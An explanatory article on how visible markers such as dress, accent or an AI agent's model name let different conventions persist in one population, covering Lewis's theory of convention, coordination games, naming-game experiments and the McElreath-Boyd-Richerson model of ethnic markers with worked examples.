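# How visible markers let several conventions coexist in one population

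## What are conventions, markers and sorted interaction?

A convention is a way of acting that each member of a group follows because the others do, though another way would have worked. Driving on the right, the words of a language and the clothes people wear to a party are all conventions. Greetings are the standard example in philosophy. Some groups shake hands, some bow and some kiss on the cheek. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) points out that any of these works, but a group has to settle on one.

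It is easy to understand why conventions differ between countries whose inhabitants rarely meet, but harder to see how different conventions can survive in one population whose members deal with each other every day. In many such cases, people can tell who follows which convention by a visible or audible sign, such as dress or accent. Among software agents, the sign may be the name of the AI model behind a message. Researchers call these signs markers, and those in several disciplines have studied whether markers allow different conventions to coexist.

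### Conventions

The philosophers W. V. Quine and Morton White saw that language is hard to explain as a convention if conventions are agreements. Nobody ever agreed to its rules, and the first agreement would have needed a language in which to make it. Most philosophers still start from David Lewis's reply in *Convention* (1969).

Lewis argued that people can coordinate without agreeing on anything, so long as each does best by doing what he expects the others to do. On a winding two-lane road, for example, drivers care little whether they keep left or right, provided that everyone keeps to the same side. A driver who has seen thousands of cars on the right and none on the left expects the next one on the right too, so he keeps right himself, which gives other drivers one more reason to expect it. Nobody needs to remember how the habit began. The police will fine a driver for taking the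 wrong side, but Lewis thought this made no important difference, because if everyone else drove on the left, a sensible driver would join them and risk the fine.

Lewis in the end settled on a definition that allows occasional exceptions, but later writers mostly discuss the stricter version that he gave before it, which has five conditions. A regularity in the behaviour of a population, in some situation that keeps coming up, is a convention if:

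1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects the others to conform;
3. everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. everyone wants all to conform, given that at least all but one do;
5. there is a rival regularity, incompatible with this one, for which everyone would want the same if at least all but one conformed to it.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

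The fourth condition excludes some stable habits. Lewis imagined a social circle in which everybody dresses alike, but many members would enjoy having a few badly dressed people to sneer at. Each member still does best by dressing like the majority, so the habit is stable, but Lewis refused to call it a convention because many of its followers do not want everybody to follow it. The fifth condition makes conventions arbitrary. There must be another regularity that people would follow if the others did, though it need not be equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) notes that we all eat, sleep and breathe, yet these are not conventions.

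Nearly every part of this definition has its critics. Margaret Gilbert objected that a circle of friends may have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner even if few of them still do so, and Ken Binmore and Richard Moore attacked the requirement of common knowledge. The second objection matters more for the study of markers. In *The emergence of segregation*, Ozaita, Baronchelli and Sánchez (2020) simulated agents that have no beliefs about what others know. Each agent has only probabilities of acting one way or the other, which it adjusts according to its payoffs. Such agents can still come to follow a convention in the looser sense that each acts as it does because the others do, though another way would also have worked.

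### The coordination game

A coordination game is a game in which both players gain by choosing the same action. In the simplest version two agents meet, and each chooses action 0 or action 1 without knowing what the other will choose. A mismatch pays each of them 1. A match pays each of them 1 + δ, where δ (delta) is the bonus for coordinating. With δ = 0.5, the value that Ozaita and colleagues use, an agent's payoffs are:

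| | Partner plays 0 | Partner plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays 0** | 1.5 | 1 |
| **Agent plays 1** | 1 | 1.5 |

The agent and its partner always receive the same amount. Mismatched players still receive something because the model assumes that they have already decided to cooperate and only have to settle how, as Paul Smaldino explains in *Coordination and norms*, a Cultural Evolution Society teaching unit.

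Suppose everyone plays 0. An agent who switches to 1 while the rest carry on will mismatch with every partner and receive 1 per meeting instead of 1.5, so it has no reason to switch. The same is true if everyone plays 1 and one agent switches to 0. Game theorists call each of these outcomes a strict Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions from which any player who deviates alone ends up worse off. The payoffs don't favour either outcome, so which one arises depends on history or luck.

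Between the two extremes, an agent's best choice depends on how many others make it. If partners are drawn at random and a share x of them plays 0, the average payoff is 1 + 0.5x for playing 0 and 1 + 0.5(1 − x) for playing 1. The two are equal when x is one half, and otherwise the more common choice has the higher payoff. In a population of 100 agents of whom 60 play 0, a 0-player matches 59 of the other 99 and expects about 1.30 per meeting, while a 1-player expects about 1.20. This majority advantage is why populations that mix freely tend towards a single convention.

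Players in this game do not care which action they match on, but real people are often attached to their own customs. Game theorists have a separate model for that, the "Battle of the Sexes", in which the players prefer different restaurants but would each rather meet at either one than not meet. One convention may also be better than the other, so that everyone would gain if they all switched to it. The simple game omits both complications, so it can be used to study what markers do when the only reason to follow either convention is that others follow it.

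### Markers

A marker is a visible trait that does not itself change the payoffs but may help others guess what an agent will do. Two agents receive 1.5 for matching and 1 for mismatching whether or not they wear red hats. Smaldino gives the example of a necktie. A man at an academic conference is likely to wear one if he is an economist and extremely unlikely to if he is an anthropologist. The tie has no direct function, but it is a clue to other habits that are harder to observe.

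A marker's usefulness depends entirely on how strongly it correlates with behaviour. For example, half of a population might wear red hats and half blue, with 90% of the reds playing 0 and 90% of the blues playing 1. Without the hats, an agent meeting a random stranger can do no better than toss a coin, and its expected payoff is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25. If it sees a red hat and plays 0, its expected payoff is 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45. If the hats were instead distributed at random among 0-players and 1-players, the agent would learn nothing from them, and its expected payoff would fall back to 1.25.

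Whether a marker can be trusted depends on the game. Ozaita and colleagues follow an explanation in which markers help people coordinate, so a misleading marker brings no gain. An agent who wears a red hat, and so leads its partner to play 0, loses its own bonus if it then plays 1. An older idea holds that ethnic markers help people direct generosity towards their own group. Its weakness is free-riding, since someone can wear the badge, collect the benefits and give nothing.

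Traffic lights work in a similar way. The colour of the light is useful because both drivers see it and act on it, though it doesn't change the damage a collision would do. Some philosophers, including Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf, treat conventions in general as arrangements in which people coordinate their actions through a signal they can all observe. A pair of markers can serve as such a signal, because both players see whether their hats have the same colour.

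### Whom one meets and what one does

Sorted interaction means meeting partners with one's own marker more often than chance would give. People may seek out those who dress or talk as they do, which sociologists call homophily, or they may simply live in the same street. Sorting does not depend on how agents behave when they meet. A man in a red hat who bows to everybody still has sorted interactions if he meets other people in red hats more often than he would by chance.

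Once agents meet a partner, they can also use the partner's marker to choose how to act. This is called marker-conditioned behaviour, as when somebody bows to people in red hats and shakes hands with people in blue ones. It is possible even when partners are matched at random, but it demands more of the agent, which has to see the marker, remember two rules and apply the right one.

Lewis counted a rule with an "if" in it as a single convention. In Oberlin, Ohio, where he grew up, the telephone system for some years cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents developed the habit that the original caller would ring back while the other person waited. The two people did different things depending on their role, but both followed the same convention. "Bow to red, shake hands with blue" is likewise a single convention, in which a person's action depends on the other person's marker.

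In the model of Ozaita and colleagues, each agent has separate action probabilities for partners with its own marker and for partners with the other marker. Two kinds of convention can result. A same-marker convention is the action that agents with one marker use among themselves. The two markers may have the same convention or different ones. A mixed-pair convention is the action used when two agents with different markers meet. Both groups must share it, since every mixed pair contains a member of each.

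This makes three kinds of pair (two reds, two blues, one of each), and each kind can settle on 0 or 1. All eight combinations are stable, because an agent who deviates alone loses 0.5 in every such meeting. In two of them, everybody does the same thing with everybody. In four, the reds' convention among themselves differs from the blues'. In the remaining two, reds and blues follow the same convention within their own color, but both switch to the other action when they meet each other.

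### Fixed and changeable markers

Ozaita and colleagues use immutable markers to represent traits that do not change or change very slowly. An accent acquired in childhood comes close to this. Other markers, such as hats, are easy to change, and people can copy them from a successful neighbour as readily as they copy his manners.

If markers are fixed, agents can change only their behaviour, and the number carrying each marker stays constant. If markers can change, the link between marker and behaviour can strengthen or weaken. It strengthens if people copy both from the same person and weakens if they copy each from a different person. A marker may also die out, and then it no longer distinguishes anyone. Whether fixed or changeable markers are more realistic depends on the trait. Ozaita and colleagues also doubt that people can always copy the most successful, because they may not know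 how well everybody else is doing. An AI agent's model name fits neither assumption neatly, because the agent cannot normally change it but whoever runs the system can do so quickly.

If agents act the same way towards everyone, two conventions can last only to the extent that sorting keeps their followers apart, and both partners miss the bonus whenever members of the two groups meet. Agents who adjust their behaviour to a partner's marker can keep separate conventions within their own groups and still match with outsiders, unless the markers can change and stop indicating how their bearers behave.

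### Measuring sorting: e and q

Two numbers describe who meets whom. The first, e, is the share of meetings that are random with respect to markers. In all other meetings, an agent meets somebody with its own marker. At e = 1 there is no sorting, and at e = 0 agents meet only others with their own marker, so a lower e means stronger sorting. Ozaita and colleagues at one point describe e as the probability that a meeting is "marked", but in their step-by-step procedure it is the random share.

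Suppose a population consists of two equal groups, red and blue, and e = 0.5. Out of 100 meetings, 50 are sorted and pair agents with the same marker. The other 50 are random. Because the groups are equal in size, half of these random meetings also pair agents with the same marker, which adds another 25. So 75% of all meetings are between agents with the same marker. For two equal groups, the general formula is 1 − e/2.

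Groups are seldom the same size. The second number, q, is the share of the population that carries the rarer marker, so it is at most one half. An agent with the rarer marker has a share e(1 − q) of its meetings with the other group, and an agent with the more common marker has a share eq. Across the population, a share 2eq(1 − q) of all meetings are between the two groups.

When q = 0.2 and e stays at 0.5, mixed meetings make up 16% of all meetings, down from 25% when the groups are equal in size. A member of the minority has 40% of its meetings with the other group, compared with only 10% for a member of the majority. Since e is the same for both groups, this difference comes entirely from their sizes.

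## Why does a population without markers usually settle on one convention?

The majority advantage gives the more common action a higher payoff when agents meet at random, but the mix of actions changes only if agents respond to that difference. Many models assume they respond through payoff-biased imitation, meaning they are more likely to copy agents who are more successful.

### How a small majority grows

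Smaldino uses a simple version of this in his Cultural Evolution Society unit. Each round, every agent looks at one other agent at random. An agent that earns x copies one that earns y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−α(y − x))),

where α sets how strongly agents react to a difference in payoff. Smaldino sets α to 1. If the two agents earn the same, the chance of copying is one half. It rises if the other agent earns more and falls if it earns less, but it never reaches zero, because people misjudge or want to explore.

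Suppose that 55 of 100 agents play 0 and 45 play 1, and that the bonus for matching is 0.5. The first round goes like this:

1. A 0-player matches 54 of the other 99 agents and expects 1 + 0.5 × 54/99 = 1.27 per meeting. A 1-player matches 44 of them and expects 1.22.
2. A 1-player who looks at a 0-player copies it with probability 0.513. A 0-player who looks at a 1-player copies it with probability 0.487.
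3. On average, 25 of the 1-players look at a 0-player, and 25 of the 0-players look at a 1-player. About 12.8 agents therefore switch to 0 and 12.2 switch to 1.

The majority gains only 0.6 agents on average. But a larger majority matches more often, so the gap in payoffs widens and the next round's gain is bigger. This is the average path if we leave out luck:

| Round | Agents playing 0 | Payoff for playing 0 | Payoff for playing 1 |
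|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 55 | 1.27 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 59 | 1.29 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 66 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| 15 | 76 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| 20 | 88 | 1.44 | 1.05 |
| 25 | 96 | 1.48 | 1.02 |

Luck matters a lot at the start, typically moving the count by four or five agents in either direction in the first round, compared with an average gain of 0.6. If we treat the count as a random walk with a slight drift, action 0 wins from this start only about 70% of the time. In a population of 1,000 with the same 55/45 split, it wins about 95% of the time, because luck averages out in larger populations. This fits Smaldino's simulations, in which the more common norm almost always spread, though the outcome was somewhat uncertain when the two norms started at similar numbers.

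He also considered copying without any bonus for matching. The number of agents playing each action then changes at random, and both actions can persist for a very long time before one dies out by chance. The bonus gives the process a direction and makes it much faster.

### What rare mistakes change

Once everybody plays 0, nobody is left to copy 1 from, so the convention lasts forever. But real people sometimes forget the custom or try something else. Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, analysed a population in which successful strategies spread but random changes of strategy, called mutations, can occur in every period. Such a population never settles permanently, so they asked which states it occupies in the long run when mutations are rare.

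In a simple model with nine agents, each agent plays whichever action paid better against the previous round's mix, except for a 1% chance of slipping and playing the other one. If the two conventions are equally good, the population switches conventions only when at least five agents slip in the same round, which happens about once in 82 million rounds. If the chance of a slip is 10%, it happens about once in 1,100 rounds.

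The population therefore spends long periods at 0 and long periods at 1, and in the long run it spends half its time at each. At almost any given moment it has one convention, so mistakes let a population change its convention but do not let two coexist.

The result changes if one convention is better. Suppose that a match on 0 now gives a payoff of 2, while a match on 1 still gives 1.5 and a mismatch gives 1. Playing 0 is then better whenever more than a third of the population plays it. Four slips in one round are enough to move the nine agents from 1 to 0, but moving them back takes seven. At a 1% slip rate, the chance per round is about 1.2 in a million for the move to 0 and about 3.5 in ten trillion for the move back. The population will therefore spend more than three million rounds at 0 for every round at 1.

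Mailath and colleagues showed that in large populations the long-run winner of such a game is the risk-dominant convention, the action that does best against a partner who is equally likely to play either. This is often, but not always, the convention with the higher payoff. Smaldino gives the example of a norm that is good when shared but harmful to anyone who follows it alone. Leaving out a benefit that everyone receives regardless of their own choice, two followers of the norm get 1 + δ each, a follower who meets a non-follower gets 1 − h, and a non-follower always gets 1. Following the norm is therefore better only if more than a share h/(δ + h) of the population follows it. With δ = 0.5 and h = 1, that share is two thirds. It takes more mistakes to reach the better norm than to leave it, so the population spends most of its time without it.

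Counting mistakes works only if agents are equally likely to make them under both conventions. In the nine-agent example, if agents made mistakes 10% of the time when the convention was 0 but only 1% of the time when it was 1, the population would spend about 70% of its time at 1, even though matching on 1 has a lower payoff.

A large population could also take far too long to switch conventions. With 99 agents and a 1% slip rate, the chance that 50 or more slip together in a given round is less than one in 10⁷¹. In practice, a large mixing population would stay permanently with whichever convention it reached first, and the long-run calculation would be of little use for predicting what anyone could observe.

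### The naming game with people

The models assume rules for how agents respond to each other, so people may not reach the same outcome. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, tested whether they do with a naming game, in which paired players each choose a label and earn a reward if the labels match. Other researchers have since run naming games with language models.

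The researchers recruited participants online and showed each pair a picture of a face. Both players had 20 seconds to type a name for it. Each player earned 50 cents if the names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't, though nobody's balance could fall below zero. Players then saw what their partner had typed and moved on to another partner, but the face stayed the same throughout the game. They didn't know how many people were playing, how many partners they had or whom they were playing with. Nobody was paid for getting the whole group to agree.

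Only the network of possible partners differed between conditions. Some groups formed a ring in which each player could meet the two nearest people on each side. Others formed a random network in which each player had four fixed partners from anywhere in the group. In the mixing condition, anyone could meet anyone.

| Network | Group sizes | Average share using the most popular name |
|---|---|---|
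| Ring, four fixed partners | 24 and 48 | 30% |
| Random network, four fixed partners | 24 and 48 | 33% |
| Everyone can meet everyone | 24, 48 and 96 | 96% |

Players in the mixing groups did worse at first, because they kept meeting new people who had heard different names. But in the groups of 24, more than 60% of players were using the leading name by round 12, and everyone was using it by rounds 20 to 22. Groups of 48 and 96 also reached agreement. Players in the ring matched quickly with their neighbours, in some cases half the time by round 4, but then got stuck. After 25 rounds, the success rate was still below 75%, and no name in any ring or random network had reached more than 45% of players.

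In both the ring and the random networks, people met the same four partners again and again, so small groups became attached to their own name before any name could spread widely. Strong clustering, where a player's partners are also partners of each other, was not necessary, since the random networks had little of it and still kept several names.

The results probably don't depend on a few popular names having had a head start. Players in each open-ended game typed more different names than there were players, up to 120 in the group of 96. The results were the same when Centola and Baronchelli gave players a list of ten names, in a different random order for each player. The evidence for the networks is thinner than for mixing groups, as it comes from only a few games of 24 or 48 people, each lasting around 25 to 30 rounds.

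The researchers' simulations suggest that the networks would have converged if the experiment had run longer. In their model, each agent remembers a list of names. When two agents interact, one says a name from its list. If the other already knows that name, both delete all their other names. Otherwise, the listener adds it. The players' choices were consistent with these rules 95% of the time. In simulated groups of 48, random networks settled on a single name within about 180 rounds, while rings took more than 1,000. After about 300 rounds, only two names were left in the ring, and which one was more common changed twice before the ring settled on one.

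This difference grows quickly with population size. In the model, quadrupling the population roughly doubles the number of rounds that a mixing population or random network needs to settle on one convention, but multiplies the number for a ring by about 16. A large enough ring could therefore keep several conventions for a very long time.

### Learners with different tastes

Players in the naming game had no reason to prefer one name over another. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when players do have preferences, in an early study with artificial agents, *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*. They trained 24 agents by reinforcement learning, so each agent learned by trial and error which behaviour earned it more reward. Each agent had its own small neural network and began with no knowledge of the game.

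The agents lived in a field of 685 berry plants in five colours. An agent earned a reward of 2 for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. It could replant unripe berries in a different colour, and berries ripened faster when more of the field had the same colour. So everyone would have gained from a field of one colour, but they disagreed about which colour it should be.

In the main long run, the largest group, 11 of the 24 agents, preferred red, and the other 13 formed groups of five, four and four with other favourites. At first each group planted its own colour. Over time, the blue group and later the yellow group also learned to plant red, and the field shifted towards red. Members of the smaller groups still got a reward of only 1 for each red berry, but there were many more ripe berries to eat.

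The starting colour could also matter more than the agents' preferences. When the researchers began each game with an entirely yellow field, four equal groups with different favourite colours learned to leave it yellow. Even when all 24 agents preferred red, they did not turn the field red.

There were limits to the majority's pull:

- If the largest group was too small, agents did little replanting in the leading colour and no colour pulled far ahead. A large group made success possible but did not guarantee it.
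- Agents stopped contributing once about 58% of the berries had the same colour, because each would rather eat than spend time planting. Convergence was therefore incomplete.
- A group of 8 could shift the field towards its own colour against a group of 16 if its members' preference was very strong.
- With four groups of equal size, the colour that the researchers made brightest won.

Unlike agents who meet in random pairs, these agents all shared one field, so two groups that kept to different colours would have slowed everyone's harvest, including their own. Each agent's avatar also took on the colour it had last planted, which gave others a clue to its recent behaviour but did not show its group. The study is therefore an imperfect test of a population without markers, but it does show that agents can drift towards the largest group's choice by habit alone, without reasoning about what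 others expect.

### When several conventions last without markers

Populations without markers tend to settle on one convention when their members mix freely. The simplest way to keep several conventions without markers is to restrict who meets whom.

Both conventions can last if the 55 agents who play 0 and the 45 who play 1 in the earlier example are arranged on a ring, with all the 0-players in one unbroken stretch, and each agent meets only the two nearest agents on either side. Few agents then ever meet one who plays the other convention. Someone in the middle of the 1-players meets only 1-players and has no reason to change, even though 0 is more common overall. The last 1-player before the border has two neighbours of each kind, so it would gain nothing by switching. The one behind it has three 1-players among its four neighbours, so it would lose by switching. Only 6 of the 200 pairs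 of neighbours are mismatched, so 97% of meetings succeed, compared with exactly half in a mixing population with the same numbers.

On a ring, the borders between stretches that use different names move back and forth at random until one stretch disappears, which is why Centola and Baronchelli's simulated rings eventually settled on one name. Adding a few long-distance links speeds this up a lot. The model then behaves like a ring at first, with local pockets competing at their borders, but later converges almost as a freely mixing population does.

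Movement can also break up local pockets. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (Shymanski, Springer and Sen, 2026) simulates agents on grids and on rings with a few long-distance links. Ordinary agents began with one convention and then followed whatever was most common around them, now and in their recent memory. A committed minority always kept to another convention and moved by swapping places with neighbours. In many configurations the whole population eventually adopted the minority's convention, and movement shortened the time more than any other factor. A majority has an advantage because other agents respond to it, but agents who refuse to respond can, with enough time, win over everyone else.

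Distance between whole groups works much like distance on a ring. If most of a villager's meetings are with other villagers, the village's convention is the best one for him to follow, whatever people do elsewhere. But a convention can also spread between groups when people see how outsiders live. Smaldino simulated two groups whose members met only within their own group but sometimes observed, and could copy, someone from the other. One norm was better once common but left its followers worse off when rare. It began with 60% of one group and 10% of the other, and it needed about a third of a group to take hold. When 1% of observations crossed between the groups, each kept its own norm. At 2%, the better norm spread to both. If the norms had been equally good, outsiders would have looked no more successful than locals, and people would have had less reason to copy them. Migration also mixes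 groups, though it can help make markers informative.

Several conventions can even last in a population where everyone meets everyone. Baronchelli notes that a generalised version of the naming game lets several conventions coexist indefinitely. We can see how this is possible by loosening one rule of the standard game. Suppose that there are two names, A and B, and that after a match an agent who knows both deletes the other name only with probability β. Agents who know only A meet agents who know both in two ways:

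- The agent who knows only A speaks. The names always match, and the listener forgets B with probability β.
- The agent who knows both speaks. Half the time it says A, and then forgets B with probability β. The other half it says B, and the listener learns B.

Adding these up gives an average change of β + β/2 − 1/2, or (3β − 1)/2, in the number of agents who know only A for each such pair of meetings. The same holds for B, and all other kinds of meeting affect A and B equally. If β is above one third, the more common name extends its lead until the other disappears. If β is below one third, agents learn second names faster than they forget them, so any lead shrinks and both names survive.

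## How do markers keep two conventions alive when agents mostly meet their own kind?

A ring keeps conventions apart by fixing who meets whom. Markers can do something similar among people who are free to move, because people can seek out partners who dress or talk as they do. *Shared Norms and the Evolution of Ethnic Markers* (McElreath, Boyd and Richerson, 2003) presents the best-known model of this, which also explains how a marker that means nothing at first can become a good guide to behaviour.

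### The model

The population consists of several large groups, such as villages. Each person has a behaviour and a marker, both either 0 or 1. People behave the same way towards every partner, and nobody can see a partner's behaviour before the meeting. McElreath and colleagues defend this last assumption with the example of a stranger who moves to a new village. The neighbours can explain some of the local rules, but the stranger will still break others, partly because people follow many rules without being aware of them.

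Each round has four steps:

1. **Meeting.** Each person plays the coordination game with one member of their own group, and a lower e means more sorting by marker.
2. **Imitation.** People copy others in proportion to their payoffs. Someone who earns 10% more than the group's average attracts 10% more imitators than an average earner. Imitators normally take over both the behaviour and the marker.
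3. **Migration.** A share m of each group leaves, and people from neighbouring groups take their place.
4. **Recombination.** Some people copy their behaviour from one person and their marker from another. The rate r measures how often this happens.

Markers in this model are therefore more like hats than like accents, since anyone can acquire a new one by imitation.

### What sorting does to the majority's advantage

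Within one group, imitation changes the share of people who play 1 by

Δp1 = δU(p1 − p0)[1 − (1 − e)R²]

per round, where:

- p1 and p0 are the shares of the group that play 1 and 0. (The article at one point calls p1 the share with marker 1, but the equation only makes sense for behaviour.)
- δ is the bonus for matching, and e is the share of random meetings.
- U is the variance of behaviour, p1 × p0. It is largest when the group is evenly split and zero when everyone does the same thing.
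- R is the correlation between behaviour and marker. It is 1 if everyone with marker 1 plays 1 and everyone with marker 0 plays 0, −1 if it is the other way round, and 0 if the marker reveals nothing.

R equals D/√(UV). D is the covariance, the share of people with both behaviour 1 and marker 1 minus the share expected if the two were unrelated. V is the variance of the marker, the product of the two markers' shares.

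The equation follows from the payoffs. In a random meeting, a 1-player matches with probability p1. In a sorted meeting, the average 1-player matches with probability p1 + R²p0, because its partner has the same marker and the marker carries information. Averaged over both kinds of meeting, 1-players earn 1 + δ[p1 + (1 − e)R²p0] and 0-players earn 1 + δ[p0 + (1 − e)R²p1]. The difference is δ(p1 − p0)[1 − (1 − e)R²]. Imitation multiplies this difference by U and divides it by the group's average payoff. The printed equation omits the division, so with δ = 0.5 the actual change is 20% to 33% smaller than it gives, but always has the same sign.

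Suppose 60% of a group plays 1, with δ = 0.5 and e = 0.3. If the marker is useless, the majority grows by 2.4 percentage points in the next round, according to the printed equation. If the marker predicts behaviour perfectly, the majority grows by only 0.7 points, because most 0-players meet other 0-players and earn the bonus almost as often as the majority does. With a perfect marker and e = 0, the majority does not grow at all.

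The term in square brackets is never smaller than e. In a group that nobody enters or leaves, the more common behaviour therefore always gains ground, unless people meet only others with their own marker and the marker predicts behaviour perfectly. Sorting by marker slows the loss of the minority's convention but does not reverse it. A second convention lasts only if something keeps supplying it, as migration does in this model.

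### How a useless marker becomes informative

Migration makes groups more alike, but it also makes markers predict behaviour. McElreath and colleagues illustrate this with two groups. In the first, 90% of people play 1 and 90% have marker 1. In the second, both figures are 10%. Within each group, behaviour and marker are unrelated.

Efferson and Lalive, in *the evolution of ethnic markers in the lab*, draw the same example with 100 people in each group. If we let colour stand for the marker and shape for the behaviour, the groups look like this:

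| | Black circles | Black triangles | Red circles | Red triangles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First group** | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| **Second group** | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| **Both together** | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

In the first group, 90% of black shapes and 90% of red shapes are circles, so colour doesn't help predict shape. Once the groups have mixed, 82% of black shapes are circles and 82% of red shapes are triangles. Nobody has changed colour or shape, but colour now helps predict shape because it indicates which group someone came from.

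Complete mixing is an extreme case, but a little migration has a similar effect. If 2.5% of each group moves to the other, 90% of people in the first group who have the usual marker play 1, compared with 75% of those who have the rarer marker. When a small fraction m of each group moves, the covariance between behaviour and marker rises by roughly m times the gap between the groups in behaviour times the gap in markers, here 0.025 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.016. If the groups have the same mix of behaviours or the same mix of markers, migration creates no covariance.

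Imitation then strengthens the link. People with the most common combination of behaviour and marker are the most likely to meet others who behave as they do, so they earn more and attract more imitators. The marker also spreads with the behaviour, because people who copy a successful neighbour's behaviour usually copy the marker too. As long as D is small, this raises the share of people with marker 1 by about 2δD(p1 − p0)(1 − e/2) per round. The increase is positive even at e = 1, when nobody uses the markers to choose partners.

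These effects reinforce each other. The more the groups differ, the more covariance migration creates between markers and behaviours, and this covariance widens the difference in markers. Recombination counteracts this by separating markers from behaviours, as does migration itself by making the groups more alike.

### What the simulations found

McElreath and colleagues could not solve the combined equations by hand, so they ran them on a computer. In their first example, 55% of one group and 45% of the other played 1. Marker 0 was more common in both groups, at 80% in the first and 70% in the second. They set m = 0.025, e = 0.25 and r = 0.1.

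After the first round of migration, these gaps produced a covariance between marker and behaviour of only about 0.0003, out of a possible 0.25. But as the small majorities grew, behaviour 1 became common in the first group and behaviour 0 in the second, so each new round of migration strengthened the link between marker and behaviour. Each group ended up with its own convention and its own marker, even though both had started with the same most common marker.

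They then varied one or two parameters at a time, keeping the others at m = 0.01, e = 0.3, r = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, and ran 100 simulations for each combination. Marked groups failed to form in several situations:

- If the same behaviour was common in both groups at the start, both usually ended up with that one convention.
- If migration was too strong compared with the bonus for matching, it evened out the behaviour of the two groups before they could grow apart.
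- If recombination was too frequent, the groups kept different conventions, but their markers did not come to indicate which was which.
- If e was too high, the result was the same as with frequent recombination, because the markers had too little influence on payoffs.

The simulations never produced stable differences in markers without stable differences in behaviour, as we would expect if markers persist only because they indicate behaviour.

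In 100 simulations with random starting conditions, marked groups also formed more often with six groups than with two. If each group is equally likely to begin with a majority for 0 or for 1, two groups start with the same majority half the time, but six groups all do so only about 3% of the time. A society with more groups is therefore more likely to start with the differences between groups that the process needs.

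McElreath and colleagues also arranged ten groups in a ring, each exchanging migrants only with its neighbours. Behaviour 1 and marker 1 were rare in three groups on one side and common in three groups on the other. Behaviour and marker were almost unrelated in both regions but strongly correlated in the groups between them. A marker is most useful near the border, where a stranger may follow either convention, and of little use in the middle of a region where nearly everyone follows the same one.

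Real ethnic markers should then be strongest near borders too. McElreath and colleagues mention data from the Lake Baringo region of Kenya that seem to fit, but they consider the data inadequate for a test. They also predict that the boundaries of norms and markers should coincide, while other cultural items, such as tools, may spread differently.

Marked groups also formed in their simulations when one convention benefited its followers more than the other. The authors expect the same of norms that require some sacrifice, provided that others punish violators severely enough. People then do best to follow the local norm, whether those around them punish selfishness or sharing. Punishment thus turns the choice into a coordination game, and a marker can indicate which norm someone is used to, though it does not by itself make people cooperate.

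### Who would switch if markers are fixed?

We can use the article's payoffs to calculate exact thresholds for when a minority would keep its convention, though the article doesn't give any. Suppose a share q of the population has the rarer marker and plays 1, while everyone else plays 0. Nobody can change marker, and everyone has to behave the same way towards all partners.

If a member of the minority keeps its convention, it mismatches only in the share e(1 − q) of its meetings that are with the majority, and expects 1 + δ[1 − e(1 − q)]. If it switches alone, it matches only with the majority and expects 1 + δe(1 − q). It does best to keep its convention if

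e(1 − q) < 1/2.

If e is below one half, this holds however small the minority is. If e is above one half, the minority has to be larger than 1 − 1/(2e) of the population:

| Share of random meetings (e) | Smallest minority that keeps its convention |
|---|---|
| below 0.5 | any size |
| 0.6 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 1 | none below 50% |

A member of the majority meets the minority in a share eq of its interactions. This share is below one half unless e = 1 and the groups are the same size, so the majority has no reason to switch conventions.

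The economist Stephen Morris gives a more general form of this condition in *Contagion* (1997), which studies networks where each player has a fixed set of neighbours and must choose one action for all of them. A group's cohesion is the smallest share of neighbours that any member has within the group. When the two actions are equally good, a group can keep one while everyone else plays the other only if the group and the rest of the population each have a cohesion of at least one half. In one of his examples, people live in families of four, and each person knows the other three members and one outsider. Three quarters of everyone's contacts are inside the family, so a family that shares a convention keeps it whatever its outside contacts do.

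A size threshold also appears in models with quite different assumptions. In *Melting Pot Or Salad Bowl* (Advani and Reich, 2015), people weigh their attachment to their own customs against the benefits of dealing with people who have other customs. Small minorities adopt the majority's practices, while those above a critical mass may keep their own and also live more separately. Data on migrants to the United States in the era of mass migration support such a critical mass. People in this model also choose whom to associate with, so e would depend partly on the size of the minority.

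The claim that a minority of any size can hold out when e is below one half assumes that the whole minority follows its convention. If some members have already switched, the others match less often among themselves. With e = 0.5 and q = 0.2, a member does better by keeping the convention only if more than 83% of the minority still follows it. In a population of 50, the minority has ten members, and the rest are better off switching once two have defected. In a population of 500, it takes 17 defections. A minority with few members is therefore much more vulnerable to mistakes and bad luck, even though the threshold is the same.

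The other qualification is about how people learn. The condition tells us what would pay best for a minority member, but someone who simply copies successful people may not find that out. With e = 0.4, q = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the payoffs are:

| | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Majority member who follows the majority's convention | 1.46 |
| Minority member who keeps its convention | 1.34 |
| Minority member who switches behaviour but keeps its marker | 1.16 |
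| Minority member who switches both | 1.46 |

Majority members earn more, so minority members may copy them. But a minority member who copies their behaviour and can't copy their marker ends up worse off, because most of its partners are still other minority members. The threshold for fixed markers therefore applies more reliably to people who learn from their own payoffs or copy only those who share their marker.

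### Who would switch if people copy markers too?

The last row of the table shows why changeable markers protect a minority convention less well. In the model of McElreath and colleagues, imitators usually copy marker and behaviour together, so a minority member who copies the majority gets the majority's full payoff from the next round onwards.

The larger type matches in a share 1 − eq of its meetings and the smaller type in a share 1 − e(1 − q), so the larger type earns more by

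δe(1 − 2q).

This is positive whenever e is above 0 and the types are unequal in size. The equation for Δp1 gives the same result when R² = 1. So a fixed marker protects a minority of any size at e = 0.4, but a marker that people copy along with the behaviour only slows the minority's decline.

The minority declines more slowly when e, the share of meetings that are random, is smaller. In a single mixed population with δ = 0.5, a minority that begins at 40% falls below 5% after 13 rounds at e = 1, 27 rounds at e = 0.5, about 140 rounds at e = 0.1 and about 1,400 rounds at e = 0.01. If each round is a year, an observer would hardly notice the decline at e = 0.01.

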